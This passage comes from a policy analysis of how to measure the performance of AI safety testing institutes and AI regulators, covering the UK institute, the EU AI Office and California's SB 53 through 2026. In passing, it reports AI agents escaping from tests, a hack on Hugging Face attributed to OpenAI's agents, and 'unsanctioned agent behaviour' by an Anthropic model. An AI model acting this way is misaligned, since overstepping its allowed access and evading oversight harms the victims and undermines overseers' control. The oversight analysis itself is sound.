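Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a closer case, because the institute did have access to it around its launch. The institute later published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the model, but according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this followed Anthropic's admission, so outsiders can't count it as a warning. The institute may have privately told Anthropic about the behaviour months earlier, but without a dated record, outsiders can't distinguish a tester that gave a good warning from one that noticed nothing.

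We can learn even less about testing from the attack on the work and pensions department. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, but at the end of November the authorities did not know who was responsible.

Like the number of crimes that police record, the number of incidents rises when people look harder. Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase is probably real, and some may come from victims who had just learned what to look for. The autumn Budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. If the unit is separate from the institute and records incidents to a fixed definition, it could supply the outside data needed to calculate a fair miss rate.

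### Testing only what developers hand over

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models has a reason to be gentle with them. After a damaging report, a company might withhold its next model, and the institute would have one fewer test to list in its yearly review. It is difficult to find out whether an institute has held back a report for this reason, because there would be no report to examine.

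A different weakness appeared in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations and did not give it to the British institute, which had tested every previous Anthropic model before release. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, replied to MPs that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

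Access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that staff were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and that Narayan said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A yearly count of models tested would barely reflect the episode, because an institute that tested eight models but missed the two most powerful would still report eight.

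A better figure is the share of advanced models that the institute tested before release. Someone outside the institute should define "advanced" beforehand, for example as any model that beats the previous year's best on an agreed test. The institute could also list the models it requested but did not get, and report how many days it had with each of the others, since a three-day test and a six-week test otherwise count the same.

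The Commons committee favours legal powers to compel access, but there are reasonable arguments against relying on them. Developers often give the American center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows testers what the models can do without them. A company compelled by law might instead supply only the minimum required and have its lawyers answer the questions. Many of the companies are also American, and a British law might lead some of them to release models in Britain later or not at all. The committee's plan for a separate regulator partly addresses this, since the institute could stay on good terms with developers while the regulator compelled access. But developers would know that the testers' findings could reach the regulator.

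Open-weight models can help show whether an institute goes easy on the companies it depends on for access, because it can download and test these models without anyone's permission. If its reports on them were consistently harsher than its reports on similar models from companies that grant access, that would be a reason to suspect leniency. But the harsher reports could also be justified, since open-weight models often have weaker safeguards and developers can't recall downloaded copies to fix a flaw.

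### Secret methods

Ilott and Leung say the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. This is a good reason, since attackers can use a published jailbreak, and a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them. But outsiders then have to take the institute's word for how good its tests are, which the public doesn't have to do with a prosecutor.

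Secrecy can also protect companies. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in December 2026 for the full text of a report by METR, an independent testing organisation. Anthropic had refused to share the unredacted version because it contained commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers' work. Byrne replied that a reason not to publish the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

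His argument applies to state institutes as well. A few people with security clearance, who report to parliament, could read a random sample of test reports each year and repeat some of the tests. To prove when it wrote its warnings, the institute could publish a digital fingerprint of each report on the day it finishes, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anybody altered a word. If an incident happened two years later, the institute could release the report and anyone could confirm that it wrote the warning at the time. An institute that warned of everything would also pass this check, so the reviewers should also see the reports whose warnings came to nothing.

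### Tests that make good headlines

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build, in just over five hours. Comparing these two times tells us very little, because the time it takes to build a test is a poor guide to how hard the test is. The time a skilled human attacker would need on the same network would be a better comparison.

The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do on an undefended network, since a test that a model completes can't show how much further it could have gone. But the simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, so an ordinary customer using the public version against a well-guarded company might make much less progress.

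Results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can complete and how fast the field seems to be advancing. An institute could therefore make progress look faster by raising the limit each year, even if every result it published were accurate. Publishing results at the same two or three limits every time would prevent this, but the institute would have to pay for runs that staff already expect to fail.

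Counting models also gives institutes a less obvious incentive to choose quick tests. An automated set of questions adds one model to the total, and so does a human uplift study with hundreds of volunteers. This is the multitask problem from the economists' model again. The British institute has resisted this incentive at least some of the time. Its study of how AI persuades people had more than 76,000 participants and appears in Beaumont's review as a single paper.

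### Pressure to find danger, and pressure to find safety

Alarming results can help an institute's budget. In October 2026, after months of incidents, the British government promised its AI safety institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is very roughly two years' spending at the institute's existing rate. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether an institute that kept finding nothing would have got the money.

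Testers also face pressure to play down flaws. Ministers want businesses to adopt AI, and developers want to release it. The American center's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST. A tester with that task has a reason to play down a flaw in an American model if a foreign regulator might act on it. The center has published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while some of its evaluations covered models that American companies have not released. Much of the imbalance has an innocent explanation, because anyone can download the Chinese models and there are no trade secrets to protect. Still, anyone who reads only the published reports will learn more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

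Two opposite pressures don't necessarily cancel out. One test is whether an institute's errors mostly point in the same direction, as an auditor would check in a police force's crime records. On cyber abilities, the British institute's estimate of eight months was too slow, and by its own account the pace of progress surprised it. Both errors understated the danger, which is some evidence against the charge that it exaggerates to win money. But they concern one subject over one year, and the institute produced the later figures that showed its earlier ones were too low.

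AI safety institutes can't make a developer fix anything, so some people think it is wrong to judge them by incidents at all. They have a good point, and Schütte makes a similar one about anti-corruption agencies and outcomes they don't control. It would be unfair to blame an institute for a flaw that it reported and a company ignored. But the institute is still responsible for looking in the right place, telling the company in time, and producing findings that hold up when someone else repeats the test.

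Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to depend less on early access, and to put more effort into helping private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. If it took their advice, it would probably test fewer models, and anyone judging it by that count would conclude that it was getting worse.

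## Measuring AI regulators that can investigate and fine

The testing institutes rely on developers' goodwill, but a few public bodies can now penalise a developer that breaks the law. These AI regulators will have investigations, orders and fines to report, as a fraud office or the SEC does. By December 2026 neither the European Commission nor California had announced a fine under its new AI safety rules, so there is still time to choose fair measures before these regulators have records to defend.

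### Who can penalise a developer

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, a Commission spokesman said in September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

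California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They must publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million.

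New York's law applies from January 2027. Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and the audits start in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state laws are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The record to December 2026

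| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | AI Office | First requests for information to model providers |
| August | California attorney general | Announces an investigation into the Hugging Face hack |
| 29 September | California attorney general | Serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October | AI Office | Asks OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests |
| 16 November | California attorney general | Sues OpenAI |
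| December | European Commission | Considers opening formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic |

Even this short list is hard to count. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. The news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but according to Mondaq, those companies had received questions about copyright and training data, and a separate set of requests covered safety.

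A request for information is also an early step that may lead nowhere. Punto Informatico's headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, announced an investigation. The Commission later said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, whose sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The AI Office could therefore count the same work as two investigations or none.

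California's enforcement figures will depend on which law the state uses. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had already concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A table of SB 53 penalties would omit this lawsuit and show zero for the year it was filed.

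Bonta also called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents". One lawsuit could count as one case or as action on dozens of incidents, so the state should publish both the number of cases and the number of incidents they cover.

### What no fines can mean

Even a strict regulator would probably have fined nobody in the four months since the AI Office got its powers. The Commission gained similar powers over the largest online platforms in August 2023 and first used them to impose a fine in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam adverts only in December 2026. At the pace of the X case, the AI Office's first fine would come around the end of 2028.

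If there are still no fines by then, several explanations will be possible, and each predicts something that an outsider could check.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Companies comply | The Office examines models and records itself and finds few breaches |
| Cases take years | Open cases keep moving, at about the speed of earlier EU cases |
| The Office misses breaches | Victims, journalists or other agencies keep finding breaches first |
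| The law has gaps | Lawyers close files because the conduct falls outside the rules |
| Leaders are reluctant | Staff recommend action and wait months for a decision |

Some evidence already suggests that compliance is incomplete. According to Mondaq, the companies that received the copyright requests had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. That doesn't prove a breach in every case, because models released before August 2025 have a transition period.

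The law may also have gaps. A Commission official told reporters that the Act would not apply during testing but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico. Companies may challenge that reading in court. In California, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

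Detection is harder to judge, because a low number of tips could mean that little is wrong or that few employees feel safe reporting. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool, and has the support of a panel of 60 scientists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. California's law also protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

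Reluctance would be the hardest to prove. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so the Commission has a diplomatic reason to delay. An auditor could compare when staff recommended each step with when leaders decided. Longer waits for American companies than for others would be suspicious, though with so few cases the difference could be a coincidence.

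### What happened with data-protection fines

Europe has eight years of experience with a similar law. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let national authorities fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover for misusing personal data. The French authority fined Google €50 million within eight months. Ireland's authority supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. It first fined one of them in December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000.

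Data protection authorities rank differently by the number of fines they impose than by the value of those fines. The Commission's second report on the GDPR, published in 2024, recorded more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Germany and Spain had imposed over half of the fines, but Ireland accounted for about two-thirds of the money. One fine of €1.2 billion on Meta made up more than a quarter of the European total. Luxembourg came second by value almost entirely because of a single fine on Amazon.

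By early 2026 the Irish authority had announced more than €4 billion in fines but received about €20 million, or 0.5%, because a court must confirm each fine and companies have appealed against most of the large ones. That percentage is a poor measure of its staff's work, since they don't control the appeals. But the possibility of keeping the money for years may matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to break the rules.

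In its first review of the GDPR, in 2020, the Commission said that people should not measure the law's success by the number of fines, because an order to stop using data, for example, can deter a company more than a fine. The argument is sound, although the Commission also had an interest in defending a law that had produced few large fines by then.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission did not have enough information to know whether Ireland was enforcing the law properly. In December 2022 the Ombudsman suggested that the Commission collect regular details of Ireland's large cases. The Commission went further and agreed to ask all national authorities every two months for a confidential list of their large cross-border investigations, including the date of each procedural step.

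A list like that can reveal a stalled case years before anyone could notice that no fine had been issued. The AI Office could start one with its first case and publish the dates even when it must withhold the details.

In 2024, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency found that staff at data-protection authorities spent so much time on individual complaints that they had little left for investigations of their own. The AI Office now has a complaint tool, so giving it a target for complaints answered could have the same effect.

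### When there are only a dozen firms

Millions of companies handle personal data, but perhaps a dozen build models powerful enough to face the strictest AI rules. Like a regulator of 40 banks, a regulator of so few firms would learn little from a random sample about how many break the rules, so it would do better to inspect all of them.

Deterrence is even harder to estimate. If a regulator warned six of 12 developers, chosen by lot, that inspectors were coming, two of the six might break a rule, compared with four of the unwarned developers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to the warned group about 28% of the time. The unwarned developers would also hear about the warnings and change their behaviour, which would spoil the comparison.

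A single case can dominate a regulator's total fines. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Because the AI Act ties its maximum fine to turnover, a total will mostly reflect which company was caught. A fine of 1% of turnover is €3 billion for a company with sales of €300 billion and €10 million for one with sales of €1 billion. Listing each fine as a share of the legal maximum would make it easier to compare the regulator's severity across cases.

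One advantage of having few firms to regulate is that inspectors can watch all of them continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and an AI regulator could assign a team to each developer. Its performance would be measured by the share of each company's legal duties that the team had checked in the past year. Teams would need to rotate, since Florida's restaurant inspectors reported more violations at places they had not visited before. According to etailment, the European Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on developers' claims.

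Random sampling still works inside a company, because a developer has thousands of internal security records even if there are only a dozen developers. Inspectors could draw 100 records at random and decide which ones described an incident that the law required the company to report. They would then check whether it had done so. This gives

reporting rate = incidents reported on time ÷ incidents that the company should have reported

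If none of the 100 records that inspectors read described a missed report, up to 3% of all the records still could, or 150 at a company with 5,000 records. Serious incidents are rare, so inspectors should also read every record that the company marked as severe.

The usefulness of the reporting rate depends on how the law defines an incident. If the state was right about the threshold, OpenAI could have had a perfect rate under SB 53 without reporting the Hugging Face hack. A regulator should therefore also record incidents that came close to the threshold, so that lawmakers know how much the definition leaves out.

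### Who found each incident first

For every known incident, a regulator can record who discovered it, when it began, and when the developer and the regulator each learned of it. The regulator can do this without a sample or a comparison group, and the records give some idea of whether companies are monitoring their own models.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face went public first, disclosing an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack started, that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping, which would make the delay longer than nine days.

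Computer security companies already publish such figures. Mandiant, which Google owns, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organisations whose breaches it investigated in 2024 had first learned of them from an outsider. The median intruder had been inside for 11 days before being detected. Most of these organisations had hired Mandiant, so the figures don't describe all breaches, but they can show a trend.

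A hypothetical regulator might record 20 serious incidents in its first year, of which developers found 12, victims five, outside testers two and the regulator one. If developers found 18 of 20 the next year, and the median delay fell from nine days to two, companies would probably be monitoring their models better. Developers' share could also rise because victims had stopped noticing incidents or companies had started reporting trivial ones. Counting only incidents above a fixed level of severity keeps trivial reports from raising the share.

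The overlap between developers' reports and outsiders' discoveries also gives a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody reported, as it does with two teams of inspectors. The estimate would probably be too low, because outsiders can rarely see an incident that stays inside a company.

### What data the laws will produce

| Source | What developers must produce | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
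| AI Act | Technical documents and summaries of training content, plus serious incident reports for the most powerful models | The summaries |
| California | A yearly safety framework, incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use | The framework, and a yearly summary of incidents |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The frameworks |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Independent safety audits | Depends on how much of the audit reports is published |

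California's first incident summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Officials must make it anonymous and combine the figures, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. Anonymity is difficult with so few companies, so officials may keep the summary vague. For example, anyone who reads the news would know that a line about one escaped model in July referred to OpenAI. Officials could give a legislative committee the full version in confidence and publish the details after two years.

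A rising number of reports may mean that reporting has improved, so it isn't necessarily bad news. The Netherlands reports some of the most data breaches per person in Europe and Greece some of the fewest, but probably not because Dutch companies are the most careless. Better reporting usually adds mostly minor incidents, so an increase confined to minor ones is more likely to be good news than an increase in severe ones.

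SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the promises in its own safety framework, so a developer that promises less is easier to find compliant. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while officials verify their claims. It lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. Officials could check every framework against the same short list of commitments and record each time a company weakens one.

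Illinois will need to check the auditors as well. The US board that oversees company auditors estimated that 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 had serious deficiencies. It mostly inspects risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is high enough to justify repeating some of the AI audits. Auditors will also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them.

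### Measures to fix now

The following measures would suit the AI Office or a state regulator. Most of the data is in records that the regulator or the developers should already keep.

| Measure | Definition | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of cases | Date of each step, from the first request to the final decision | Staff close cases early to look quick |
| Coverage | Share of the most powerful models that the regulator examined itself in the past year | Shallow examinations |
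| Reporting rate | Share of reportable incidents in sampled company records that the company reported on time | Companies stop writing things down |
| First finder | Who found each serious incident, and how long after it began | Disputes over when an incident began |
| Confirmed fixes | Share of ordered corrections that still work when inspectors test them again | Regulators order only easy corrections |
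| Fines | Each fine as a share of the maximum, with the amounts under appeal and collected | Regulators prefer companies that settle |
| Closed files | Number closed without action, by reason | Vague reasons |

None of these measures should have a target in the first few years, because nobody knows what a normal level is. An agency that had to meet a coverage target might run the quick automated tests that also inflate the institutes' totals. Publishing the definitions now matters more, because once the AI Office has fined a large company, the Office's leaders will be tempted to prefer a measure that includes the fine, and its critics one that leaves it out.

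As with the testing institutes, someone outside the regulator should decide which models count as the most powerful, and also which incidents count as serious. Otherwise the regulator could improve its coverage by shortening either list.

### How the AI Act provides for its own evaluation

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires member states to tell the Commission every year about the fines they have imposed and any related court cases. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the AI Office is working and whether it needs more powers or resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole, including national authorities' resources, member states' penalties and whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency. A further assessment of enforcement is due by August 2031.

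The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be evaluating itself in 2028. The Act calls for these evaluations but sets out no way to measure good enforcement. If the Office works at the speed of the X case, it will have imposed no fine by August 2028, when the first evaluation is due, and the evaluators will have to judge it by its open cases, its examinations of models and how it learned of incidents.

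The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, could give a more independent view by reviewing a sample of the Office's files, including closed ones. Both evaluations will need figures from the Office's first two years. Staff can look up the date of a fine later, but they probably can't find out who first noticed an incident in 2026 unless somebody recorded it at the time.
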